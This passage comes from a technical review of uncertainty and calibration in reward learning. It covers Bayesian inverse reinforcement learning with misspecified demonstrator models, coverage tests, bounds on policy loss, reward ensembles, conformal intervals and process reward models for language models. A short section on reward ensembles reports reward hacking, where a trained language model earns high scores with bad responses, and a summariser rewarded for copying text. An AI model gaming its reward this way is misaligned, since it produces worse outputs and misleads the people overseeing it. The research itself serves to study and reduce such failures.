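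Detection also took longer when the robot began with more confidence in its model. A robot that starts at even odds needs evidence of 9 to 1 to become 90% sure that its model is wrong. A robot that starts out 99% sure of its model needs evidence of 891 to 1, or about three times as many equally informative observations.

These times are lower bounds because they are based on the person moving in the most revealing way possible. Bajcsy and colleagues warn designers that a robot can't react in time if it replans at longer intervals than these, and advise making robots more cautious around people in tight spaces.

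### Adding the missing feature

Lowering β stops the robot from learning something false, but it doesn't teach the robot what the person wants. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the robot learn a new feature by asking for "feature traces" when its estimate of β falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it steadily away, then repeats this in other directions.

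A neural network learns a function whose value falls along each trace. Each state should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 states supplies 741 comparisons. The robot adds the learned function to its features and then reinterprets the original correction. This puts probability on rewards that the old prior excluded.

In three tasks with a robot arm, rewards learned this way were closer to the true reward than those from a deep IRL method that learned from expert demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. On average, their features were less accurate than an expert's, but not significantly (p = 0.096). These features still produced better rewards than the deep IRL method.

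The researchers told these participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify and teach the feature behind their own correction. Spurious correlations also made it hard for the network to learn from positions and orientations together, so the researchers gave it only one or the other, which requires knowing in advance which of them matters. If a robot treats the learned function as exact, its reward posterior will also leave out any error in that function, and its intervals for the weights will be too narrow.

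*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to robots that help a person steer towards a goal. When none of the known goals explains the person's input, the robot hands back control, watches the person finish the task and adds the new goal to its list.

### What β cannot distinguish

A low β shows that the model fits badly but not why. In the cup example, a careless person who does want the cup low, with β = 0.2, would take the lower route on 55% of trips, which matches the 11 out of 20 the robot saw. More demonstrations would eventually reveal the careless person's goal, but the robot needs another feature to learn the goal of the person protecting their clothes. Bobu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their method also can't tell a missing feature from a wrong demonstrator model.

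Offering the same pair of routes several times would help distinguish the careless person from the one with the unmodelled goal. The careless person would take each route about half the time, while the person with the unmodelled goal would always take the same one. However, someone with a consistent bias, such as never noticing one of the routes, would also take the same one every time.

The failure is more dangerous when β stays high. Suppose the laptop is next to the person, so the route farther from their body is also farther from the laptop on 19 of the 20 trips, and is the lower route on 10. With the same nine values of β, the robot becomes 99.98% sure that the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop, and puts 96% of the posterior on β = 3. Nothing triggers a warning because the model fits the person's choices very well. If someone later moves the laptop to the far end of the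 table, the robot may carry the coffee close past the person's chest.

The last row of the table above shows this. Pooling the demonstrations lowered β only because some of the 12 people took routes that ignored the laptop, but a household robot may learn from one person who always takes the misleading kind of route.

A longer list of features makes it less likely that the true one is missing but more likely that a wrong one fits. With two features unrelated to the person's choices, the chance that at least one matches 15 or more of 20 choices is 4%. With 50, it is 65%. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) calls this the method's greatest drawback. More varied data makes it harder for one wrong hypothesis to explain everything, but how much is enough is an open question.

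### Features that people neglect

Even when the robot's feature set includes a feature, the robot can infer the wrong weight for it if the person ignores that feature while demonstrating. Suppose someone's true weight on distance from the laptop is 1, but they forget about it, so their choices are evenly split on that feature. After 100 choices, a learner that assumes β = 1 has a 90% interval for the weight from −0.33 to 0.33. If the learner uses this posterior as its prior for the next round of teaching, it starts that round with very little probability on the true weight.

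Demonstrations alone can't show whether a person neglected a feature or doesn't care about it. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* therefore requests new demonstrations for features that vary unusually widely between the original demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the targeted demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on average, while extra demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. When the robot did not assume that people had attended to the feature it named, the same targeted demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017.

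Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, repair the prior. They keep the posterior for the well-taught features, make the prior flat for the neglected ones, and concentrate it near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant. The robot then asks the person to choose between two trajectories at a time. In simulations, the repaired prior gave 13% more reward on average after five questions than the unrepaired posterior. It also did significantly better in a study with 12 people, but in that study the researchers sorted the features correctly in advance.

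The method can also include questions that direct people to features they have neglected, and this exposed a problem with its limit on the length of the weight vector. The limit is one, so a weight of 0.9 on one feature leaves at most 0.44 for any other. When the simulated person had neglected one feature, performance peaked after a few such questions and then declined, because the growing weight on that feature forced down the weights on the well-taught ones.

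If the robot wrongly treats a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information, but later answers can replace it. If it wrongly treats a relevant feature as irrelevant, ordinary answers can still outweigh the prior, though this takes longer. But when the robot tells people to focus on the neglected features, its likelihood leaves out all the others, so no number of such answers would correct the second mistake.

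## Coverage tests of Bayesian IRL posteriors

Most of the experiments described so far scored a posterior by its log loss, its mean or the regret of the resulting policy. None of these scores shows whether a 90% interval contains the true reward 90% of the time. Researchers have to test this by simulating many demonstrators with known rewards and counting how often the interval contains the true one. A few studies have done so, nearly always with demonstrators who behave as the learner assumes.

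### How a coverage test works

The tester draws rewards from the prior, simulates demonstrations and counts how often the inferred 90% interval for each reward contains the true value. If the true coverage is 90%, the measured coverage will usually be between 84% and 96% with 100 independent repetitions, and between 89.4% and 90.6% with 10,000.

A single coverage figure can be right by accident. Suppose an algorithm returns normal posteriors whose centre is one standard deviation too high and whose width is 39% too large. Its 90% intervals still contain the true value 90% of the time, but when they miss, the true value is nearly always below them.

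Simulation-based calibration (Talts et al.) catches such errors because it records a rank instead of a hit or a miss. The tester takes, for example, 19 independent samples from each posterior and counts how many fall below the true value, which gives a rank from 0 to 19. If the computation is correct, then for any given dataset the true value and the 19 samples are 20 independent draws from the same distribution. Each rank therefore has a 5% chance of occurring, and a histogram of the ranks is flat.

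The shape of the histogram shows what kind of error the algorithm makes. If its posteriors are half as wide as they should be, ranks 0 and 19 each turn up about 19% of the time, which puts a peak at both ends. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and posteriors centred too high produce a slope, with too many low ranks. Each reward needs its own histogram, and errors in how the rewards vary together can remain even when every histogram is flat. In the earlier bus and train example, an approximation that treated the two rewards as independent would pass the test for each one separately. The tester would have to rank the difference between the two rewards to see the error.

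Neither test can detect an algorithm that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior. The true rewards are drawn from the prior, so 90% of them fall inside its 90% interval. A coverage figure therefore needs an accompanying measure of how much the posterior differs from the prior.

### Why passing does not validate the demonstrator model

Passing a coverage test is evidence only that the posterior was computed correctly, because the test data are simulated from the learner's own assumptions. The test can therefore miss large errors in those assumptions, as an example shows.

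Suppose people's preference for A over B varies with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learner's prior matches this. The learner assumes β = 1. The table gives the approximate coverage of its 90% intervals, averaged over people.

| Choices observed | Preference, if people's β is 1 | Preference, if people's β is 0.5 | Probability of choosing A, if people's β is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
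| 10 | 90% | 74% | 94% |
| 100 | 90% | 45% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 17% | 90% |

Simulation-based calibration would generate choices with β = 1, so it could produce only the first column of results. The learner would pass at every sample size, however the real people made their choices.

The table also shows that a wrong demonstrator model harms coverage less when data are scarce, because the correct prior still largely determines the posterior. A test with few demonstrations could therefore make a bad model look acceptable.

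### A sampler and two approximations on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested coverage directly on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds. They drew the reward of each square from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A simulated expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of at most five steps each, so the learner saw at most 25 actions.

They compared three methods. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues (2024) introduced, draws samples from the posterior and served as the reference. Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler proposes a reward function and must then solve a planning problem to find its Q-values. ValueWalk proposes the Q-values and computes the reward from them, which is much cheaper:

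R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

QVIRL, the new method in the 2026 paper, fits a joint normal distribution to the Q-values and derives the reward distribution from the same equation. It has to model how the Q-values vary together. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the Q-value of an action and the value of the state it leads to each have a standard deviation of 3. The reward's standard deviation is then 4.0 if the two are independent but only 1.3 if their correlation is 0.9.

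AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) fits a normal distribution to the rewards but keeps only a single estimate of each Q-value. A penalty with weight λ pulls the reward for each state and action towards the one value that the Bellman equation allows given those estimates. The reward posterior therefore leaves out the uncertainty about the Q-values and is too narrow.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
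|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the posterior at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance of predicted action probabilities from ValueWalk's (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The standard errors on the coverage figures are between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain AVRIL's result. A poor choice of λ cannot explain it either, because Bajgar and colleagues chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on ten separate grids. They also showed in a 3 × 3 grid that AVRIL is sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states, while at λ = 0.1 the posterior was essentially the prior.

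The learner's assumptions almost exactly matched the process that generated the data. All the methods used the expert's true β and the grid's true dynamics, and their prior was the distribution that generated the rewards. The results therefore show that ValueWalk and QVIRL handle the computation well, but they provide no evidence about human demonstrators.

The prior was slightly mismatched to the test environments. After drawing the rewards, Bajgar and colleagues made about 10% of the squares terminal at random, then also made the 10% with the highest rewards terminal. A learner that knows which squares are terminal should expect higher rewards there, but the prior treated all squares alike. If a learner just reported this prior, its 90% intervals would contain the true reward in about 71% of terminal squares and 94% of the others, although the average would still be 90%. This mismatch might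 help explain why ValueWalk's coverage was three standard errors below 90%, but the sampling runs may also have been too short.

Much of the good coverage probably comes from using the correct prior. If the log density in the table is an average over squares, the prior alone would score about −2.52. ValueWalk's −2.43 is only slightly better, which is unsurprising because it infers 64 rewards from 25 actions.

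QVIRL's coverage was as good as ValueWalk's, but its predicted action probabilities were almost as far from ValueWalk's as AVRIL's were. QVIRL also did worse than ValueWalk when the policy had to guard against bad outcomes. For each method, Bajgar and colleagues trained a policy to maximise average return over the worst 10% of rewards in that method's posterior, then evaluated the policies under ValueWalk's posterior. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible, QVIRL's policy scored 50 in the worst 10% of cases and ValueWalk's scored 62. Good coverage for each square does not guarantee that the posterior is accurate about rare combinations of rewards under which a policy does badly.

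Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL with the wrong β. They used four values, from nearly random to nearly optimal behaviour, and tested every pairing of the expert's β with the learner's assumed β. Assuming a slightly unreliable expert was generally safer than assuming one who was too reliable, and with little data it worked better than assuming the true value. But they measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, so the experiment doesn't show how the wrong β affected the reward intervals.

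### Bounds on policy loss

Brown and Niekum (2017) also tested how often their upper bound on a policy's loss held. They based the bound on the value at risk. The 0.95 value at risk is the loss that the policy has only a 5% posterior probability of exceeding.

A finite sample gives only an estimate of this quantile, so they take a slightly larger loss as the bound. With N sampled losses in ascending order and a quantile α, they use the one in position

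k = Nα + 1.645 √( Nα(1 − α) ) − ½, rounded up

The sampler keeps 495 rewards, so the bound for α = 0.95 is the 478th smallest loss, slightly above the sample's 95th percentile. If the samples are independent, this margin gives 95% confidence that the bound is at least as high as the posterior's true quantile. The margin does not account for errors in the posterior itself.

They tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain, drawing the true rewards from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior. The demonstrations were optimal, and they set c, their name for β, to 100, which models a nearly perfect demonstrator. For policies from another IRL algorithm, the 0.95 bound held in 98% of trials and the 0.99 bound in all of them.

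A high enough bound would also hold every time, so the size of the bound matters too. The 0.95 bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. An earlier theoretical bound was 143, 64 and 48 on the same tasks, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

Brown and Niekum then made the demonstrator take a random action 20% of the time. No value of c describes this demonstrator exactly, because a Boltzmann demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this one makes both equally often. With c = 50, the bound was often below the true loss. At that setting, many random slips count as strong evidence about the reward. With c above 1 and up to 10, the bound was highly accurate and still tighter than a worst-case bound.

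This is the closest published experiment to a coverage test with a wrong demonstrator model. However, it tests an upper bound on policy loss, which can hold more often than stated because it is cautious. Brown and Niekum also removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations. The likelihood therefore does not depend on how often the demonstrator chose each action in a state, and a rare mistake counts as much as a frequent good choice.

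They also checked bounds for deliberately bad policies, which they made by changing the optimal policy's action in up to 64 of the 81 squares. With one demonstration, every bound except the 0.99 bound became less accurate. With nine demonstrations, the bounds still held more than 95% of the time. The test is harder than it looks because the Bayesian guarantee applies only to policies chosen without knowing the true reward, and these were made by altering the policy that is optimal for that reward.

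Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, extended the approach to Atari games played from screen images. They define their aim as a coverage requirement, a lower bound on performance that holds with probability at least 1 − δ under the true reward. To make sampling feasible, they train a neural network on ranked demonstrations, freeze all but its last layer, and compute a posterior over only that layer's weights. This treats the learned features as exact, so if no weighting of them reproduces the game's score, the prior has excluded the true reward. The bounds ranked policies accurately in their experiments, but accurate ranking is easier to achieve than coverage, since bounds that are all too high by the same amount still give the right ranking.

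### Credible regions in inverse optimization

Inverse optimization, a close relative of IRL from operations research, infers what someone was trying to minimise from a series of one-off decisions, such as production plans. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026) tested the coverage of 95% credible regions for 20 unknown weights. They fixed the scale by setting the weight vector's length to one.

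They considered two ways decisions could be imperfect. Either the person decides optimally but the decision is recorded with an error, or the person's weights shift slightly before each decision. In both cases the learner inferred the amount of noise along with the weights.

They varied the type of constraint, the amount of noise and the number of decisions across 40 settings, with 100 repetitions each. Coverage was between 93% and 99% in every setting and averaged 95.6%. It was good for both very wide and narrow regions. With linear constraints, less noise and errors in the record, the posterior's reported angular spread fell from about 43 degrees after 50 decisions to 3 degrees after 1,000.

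Chan and colleagues used the same true weights in every repetition, with all 20 equal. They therefore tested coverage for a single person, which Bayes' theorem does not guarantee. A uniform prior over directions makes such coverage easier to achieve, since no direction is unusual under it, but testing one set of weights cannot show that coverage is equally good for all others.

With linear constraints, many different weights lead to the same decision. One of Chan and colleagues' algorithms picks one of these weights and treats it as if it had been observed. This could have made coverage worse, but coverage remained good. However, they always paired each algorithm with the kind of noise it assumed. Running the algorithm for recording errors on data from people whose weights shift would be a simple test of a wrong demonstrator model.

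### Active learning with a stated failure rate

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next. The goal is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that

P( regret ≥ ε | D ) ≤ δ

This probability comes from the reward posterior, so it equals a real failure rate only if the posterior is calibrated for regret. The guarantee holds even though the learner chooses its own questions, because the posterior already accounts for everything the learner saw when it chose them. The paper assumes that β and the prior are correct, and the guarantee no longer holds if either is wrong.

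Their method asks for the demonstration that should reveal most about whether the current policy's action in each state is best, nearly best or clearly worse. They prove that while no policy meets the PAC condition, some state always offers at least a minimum expected amount of information:

δ (1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / [ 4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| ]

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it must eventually reach the condition. The resulting limit on the number of demonstrations is extremely loose. For a 10 × 10 grid with 5 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 9 trillion. In their experiment with these settings, a variant that focuses on frequently visited states needed about 50 single-action demonstrations. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the learner cannot get stuck, as an earlier method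 did when it kept asking about a "jail" square where every action was equally good.

In that experiment, the policy's true regret had also reached zero after about 50 demonstrations. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only 16 random grids, too few to check a 10% failure rate. Even if policies failed 17% of the time, 16 trials would have a 5% chance of showing no failures.

### Checks on real people

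The true rewards of real people are unknown, so researchers usually test predictions of their behaviour. They can hide some of a person's choices from the learner and score the probabilities it assigns to those choices. They can also run a posterior predictive check, which draws rewards from the posterior, simulates a new dataset from each, and compares some feature of the simulated datasets with the real data. If almost none of the simulations resemble the real data on that feature, the model is wrong in a way that affects that feature.

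Whether simulated data reveal an error depends on which feature is compared with the real data. The person in the earlier example makes 50 decisions, each lasting 20 recorded steps, and picks A 73% of the time. A learner that treats these steps as 1,000 independent choices will reproduce the share of A choices. But its simulated datasets will switch between A and B about 393 times, while the real data switch about 19 times. Comparing the number of switches therefore reveals the mistaken assumption of independence, which reduces the coverage of 95% intervals to 34%.

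Checks of this kind cannot detect some errors. For example, testing the observer who overestimated the commuter's β on hidden mornings would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong reward still correctly predicts the choices between bus and train. The same is true of errors along any unidentifiable direction.

Holding out whole situations is a stronger test than holding out random choices. Over 100 mornings with the bicycle available, the observer's forecast of about 55 bicycle trips would be 3.7 standard deviations above the real average, so the test would usually reveal the error. The competing rewards must predict different behaviour in the held-out situation. Even then, a failure could come from β, the prior or a missing feature.

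The comparison of QVIRL and AVRIL gives further reasons for caution. In the 3 × 3 grid, AVRIL's Q-values stayed close to zero but still gave action predictions consistent with the demonstrations, while its reward posterior was hundreds of times too narrow in some states. On larger tasks, where no exact posterior was available, Bajgar and colleagues used the log-likelihood of held-out actions instead. In the Atari game Pong, AVRIL scored −8.8 and IQ-Learn, which returns a single estimate, scored −12.4, a difference within the margin of error. AVRIL therefore predicted the expert's actions about as well as IQ-Learn, but its policy averaged −5.2 points in the game, while IQ-Learn's averaged 20.0.

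A researcher could also ask people what they want and check whether the answers fall inside the intervals. Stated preferences help most with questions that behaviour cannot settle, such as whether the driver enjoys the coast road or only the beach. But people's answers contain errors too. If the error in a stated value has the same standard deviation as the posterior, calibrated 90% intervals will contain the stated value only about 76% of the time. An analyst who ignored this error would wrongly conclude that the posterior was overconfident. The same misconception may also affect both what people say and what they do, as when a smoker in denial says that smoking is worth the risk.

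The most direct option is to give people a reward to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues and Milli and Dragan did. The researcher then knows the true reward and can count how often the intervals contain it, while the demonstrations still include real human errors. Ghosal and colleagues' 35 trials would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points at 90% coverage, or more if trials from the same person are similar. People may still pursue an assigned reward differently from their own goals.

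### A coverage test with the wrong demonstrator

No published study appears to have measured how often reward intervals contain the true reward when the demonstrator model is deliberately wrong. The closest tests are Brown and Niekum's with noisy demonstrations, which checked bounds on policy loss, and QVIRL's with a wrong β, which checked action probabilities.

The missing experiment could be run mostly with existing tools. The researcher would draw rewards for random gridworlds from a known prior, choosing the terminal squares independently of the rewards. Six kinds of demonstrator would then act in each grid. The control would follow the Boltzmann model with β = 2. Of the other five, one would have β = 0.5, one would plan only three steps ahead, one would still be learning the task, one would repeat each decision for several steps, and one would care about a feature that the learner's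 prior leaves out. ValueWalk would infer the reward each time, assuming β = 2. Any coverage error in the control group would come from the computation, so any further loss of coverage in another group would come from the wrong model.

The number of demonstrations should range from about 5 to 500, because a correct prior can make a bad demonstrator model hard to detect when data are scarce. The researcher should measure coverage separately for the rewards, the action probabilities and the regret, with regret measured both in the original grid and after moving some walls. It would also help to separate the parts of the reward that can be identified from behaviour from those that cannot. In theory, with β = 0.5, coverage of the identifiable part will fall steadily as demonstrations accumulate, while coverage of the action probabilities will stay near 90%. The short-sighted demonstrator should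 reduce both, since there may be no reward that reproduces its behaviour exactly.

The same simulations could test the proposed repairs, such as inferring β jointly with the reward or tempering the likelihood. With 1,000 rewards for each combination of demonstrator and data size, the standard error of each coverage estimate would be about 1 percentage point. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) report that ValueWalk took about five minutes on one processor thread to draw 1,000 samples for a 10 × 10 grid. At that speed, testing six demonstrators at three data sizes without any repairs would take about 12 hours on the 128-thread machine they used.

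## Calibration of reward ensembles and language reward models

The coverage tests in small gridworlds used posteriors that a computer can sample from. Language model developers train reward networks with up to billions of parameters, and nobody can compute an exact posterior for a network that size. Developers often use a reward ensemble instead and treat disagreement among its members as a measure of uncertainty about the reward.

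### Learning a reward from comparisons

A language reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a labeller has marked the better one. They then train a chatbot to write responses that score well. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

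The training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, then

P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / [ exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′)) ]

When β is fixed at 1 in the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, careless labellers make every difference in reward look smaller than it is.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to that prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. The same was true of the commuter's choices between train and bus. Suppose three ensemble members score a pair of responses at 5 and 4, 0 and −1, and −3 and −4. All three give the first response a 73% chance of being preferred, so they agree on everything that can be tested with the data. Yet their scores for that response have a standard deviation of 4.0, which makes the ensemble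 look very uncertain.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, warns that developers often overlook this. Its remedy is to penalize the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which would pull all three members towards 0.5 and −0.5 and remove the disagreement. This is a convention, like setting the bus's reward to zero. It does no harm when ranking responses to one prompt, but the scores still can't be used to tell whether the better response is good enough to send.

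Another option is to measure disagreement about reward differences, where the constant cancels. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) did this with ten reward models on four benchmark datasets. The variance of the ten scores for a preferred response ranged from 3 to 14. The difference between the scores for the preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially, so constants alone did not explain the disagreement.

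These ten models were less independent than ten separately trained models would be. The researchers partly trained one model, froze it, and trained ten linear output layers on it using the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. A linear layer on fixed features has a single best fit unless some features are redundant, so longer training would have brought all ten to the same scores, whether or not those scores were correct. At the learning rate they used, training could move each weight by only about 0.01, which is about the size of a typical random starting weight. Some of the disagreement among the models therefore probably came from their starting weights, and if so, its size is a poor guide to the size of the error.

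### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers call a reward model calibrated if its predicted preference probabilities match how often labellers choose each response. Among pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance, labellers should choose that response 80% of the time. For an ensemble, calibration can also mean that the members disagree most where their average prediction is most wrong, and an ensemble can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

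The usual measure of the match with labels is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts n predictions into bins by predicted probability and computes

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × | f_m − p_m |

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, p_m is their average, and f_m is how often the predicted preference occurred. If half of the predictions average 80% but come true 70% of the time, and the other half are exactly right, the ECE is 0.05.

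A reward model can have a low ECE even if its predictions don't distinguish better responses from worse ones. *RewardUQ* counts each pair in both orders, so a model that always predicted 50% would have an ECE of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns about this weakness. Coverage tests have the same weakness when an algorithm returns only the prior.

The ECE also doesn't distinguish between aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data could. If ten ensemble members all predict 50%, they agree that labellers are evenly split, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If five predict 99% and five predict 1%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic because more labels could settle the question. An ensemble is useful mainly because it might separate the two.

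A reward model can agree perfectly with its labels and still learn the wrong reward. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and ended up with a system that copied the opening sentences. Its developers blamed hurried labellers, who preferred copied text because they could quickly be sure it was accurate. A reward model with an ECE of zero on those labels would still reward copying.

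### A weak link between disagreement and error

Gleave and Irving tested both kinds of calibration on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They replaced the last layer of a pretrained language model with random weights, fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons, and repeated this to build an ensemble. They trained each member on a different random half of the data. The predicted probabilities matched the labels well, and the match improved with larger models and more data.

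The ensemble members' disagreement was much less useful. Requesting labels for the comparisons they disagreed about most improved accuracy no faster than choosing comparisons at random. To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42.

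This test was favourable because the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model. Human labellers could depart from it in ways that would cause the same errors in every ensemble member.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.3. Disagreement between members reflects only the individual part. With ten members, a 90% interval based on that disagreement would contain the true reward only about 38% of the time. Adding members averages out the individual errors and makes the estimate of disagreement more precise, but it doesn't reduce the shared error.

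In 2023, Eisenstein and co-authors found evidence of shared errors when they used ensembles to train language models. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores with bad responses, but did not eliminate it, because every member gave high scores to some of the same bad responses. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, although they too shared some errors. Separate pretraining is expensive, and most later methods avoid it.

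### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward.

| Method | Where the variation comes from | What every version shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks that read the same language model's output | The whole language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small adjustments to the model's layers | The pretrained weights under the adjustments |
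| Dropout | 20 random masks that switch off part of the input to the last layer | The rest of the fine-tuned model |
| Bayesian linear head | A normal approximation to the posterior for one linear output layer | The whole language model |

All four begin with a single pretrained model, so none can reveal an error that comes from pretraining.

Each method returns a score and an uncertainty u, and its bounds on the reward are the score plus or minus a multiple of u. The researchers convert these into bounds on the preference probability. They then measure a "bound calibration error", which is above zero only when the average lower bound in a bin is above the observed frequency or the average upper bound is below it.

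This is a much weaker test than coverage. Bounds of 0% and 100% on every pair would pass with zero error. Averaging can also hide failures. Suppose the lower bound is 60% for a group of pairs, and the true probability is 50% for half of them and 90% for the rest. The observed frequency would be 70%, so the error would be zero even though half of the bounds are wrong.

To rank the methods, the researchers call a prediction confident if the bounds for the two responses don't overlap, and compute

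score = CT / [ W + 0.2(1 − W) ] − CF / [ (1 − W) + 0.2W ]

W is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, CT is the share it ranks confidently and correctly, and CF is the share it ranks confidently but wrongly. A model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with CT at 60% and CF at 5%, scores 0.58. With the same accuracy, it would score 0.40 if it were confident about every pair.

The researchers tuned each method on about 62,000 comparisons, keeping only settings with a reasonable calibration error, and tested the tuned methods on the RewardBench benchmark. They repeated the training on two other datasets, with language models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was best in every case. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most. The ensemble of heads and the Bayesian linear head did much better on a model already tuned as a reward model than on a general-purpose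 one. The adapter ensemble and dropout depended less on the starting model because they adjust more of the network. Gains tapered off in larger models, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

For two representative models, every method had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound calibration error below 0.01. Across all settings, the ECE was usually below 0.1 and the bound calibration error below 0.04, with a sharp rise for the ensemble of heads on the largest general-purpose model.

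These results are useful for choosing a method but provide little evidence about whether u tracks error. A method that gave every response the same u would be confident whenever two scores were far apart, and such predictions are more often right. It could therefore rank well even though its u gave no information about where it was likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving's correlation test does not have this problem.

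The Bayesian linear head ranked first in most settings and most closely resembles the reward posteriors discussed so far, but its bounds are not credible intervals. To save computation, the researchers omitted a factor of at most one quarter that should multiply each comparison's contribution to the posterior precision. Where the data outweigh the prior, this makes the estimated standard deviation, u, at most half the correct value. They then set the bounds u/2 above and below the score, so a 90% credible interval would be more than six times as wide.

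### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that requires neither a prior nor a demonstrator model. It checks a method's intervals on held-out examples and widens them until enough examples fall inside. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a reward model that learns from numerical ratings and predicts a series of quantiles for the rating.

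The quantiles divide the scale into slices that should each hold the same share of the probability. For each held-out response, the method counts how many neighbouring slices an interval needs to include the actual rating, always choosing the narrowest run of that many slices. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90%, it sorts these counts and uses the 900th smallest as the number of slices in every new interval. If a new response comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its count is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so its interval contains the actual rating at least 90% of the time.

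This guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new response with any held-out one would not change the probabilities. Like the guarantee from Bayes' theorem, it holds only on average. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual prompt and response as the held-out set grows. That stronger result requires independent samples from one distribution, predicted quantiles that converge to the true ones, and a rating distribution with a single peak.

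RLHF can violate exchangeability because it changes the chatbot's responses. Suppose intervals contain 97% of ratings for ordinary responses and 27% for strange ones, and 10% of the held-out responses are strange. Overall coverage is then 90%. If training makes half of the chatbot's responses strange, coverage falls to 62%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift like this could make their intervals less reliable.

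The intervals also cover a recorded rating, which can differ from what the rater wants. If hurried raters favour copied sentences, the intervals will correctly predict high ratings for copying. Disagreement among raters can also widen the intervals, so a wide interval doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks data.

Pan and colleagues measured prediction error on the half of the test responses where each method was most confident. On UltraFeedback, one of three datasets, the mean squared error was 1.48 for a random half, 0.47 for the half chosen by an ordinary ensemble and 0.38 for the half chosen by their own method. Much of the ensemble's improvement came from choosing responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. As a share of the variation in ratings, its error fell only from 44% to 37%. Their own method reached 21%. Some of that improvement may come from better predictions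 rather than better estimates of uncertainty, and none of these figures measures coverage.

### Process reward models and measured success rates

Process reward models score each step of a language model's reasoning. Developers often read the score as the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there. Unlike a person's true reward, this probability can be measured. Park and colleagues measured it by having six language models continue many times from the same partial solutions and counting the correct answers.

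The main process reward model tested gave scores that were too high. Its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500, whose mathematics problems resemble its training data, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder problems from the AIME competition. The overestimates were worst for weak models and hard problems.

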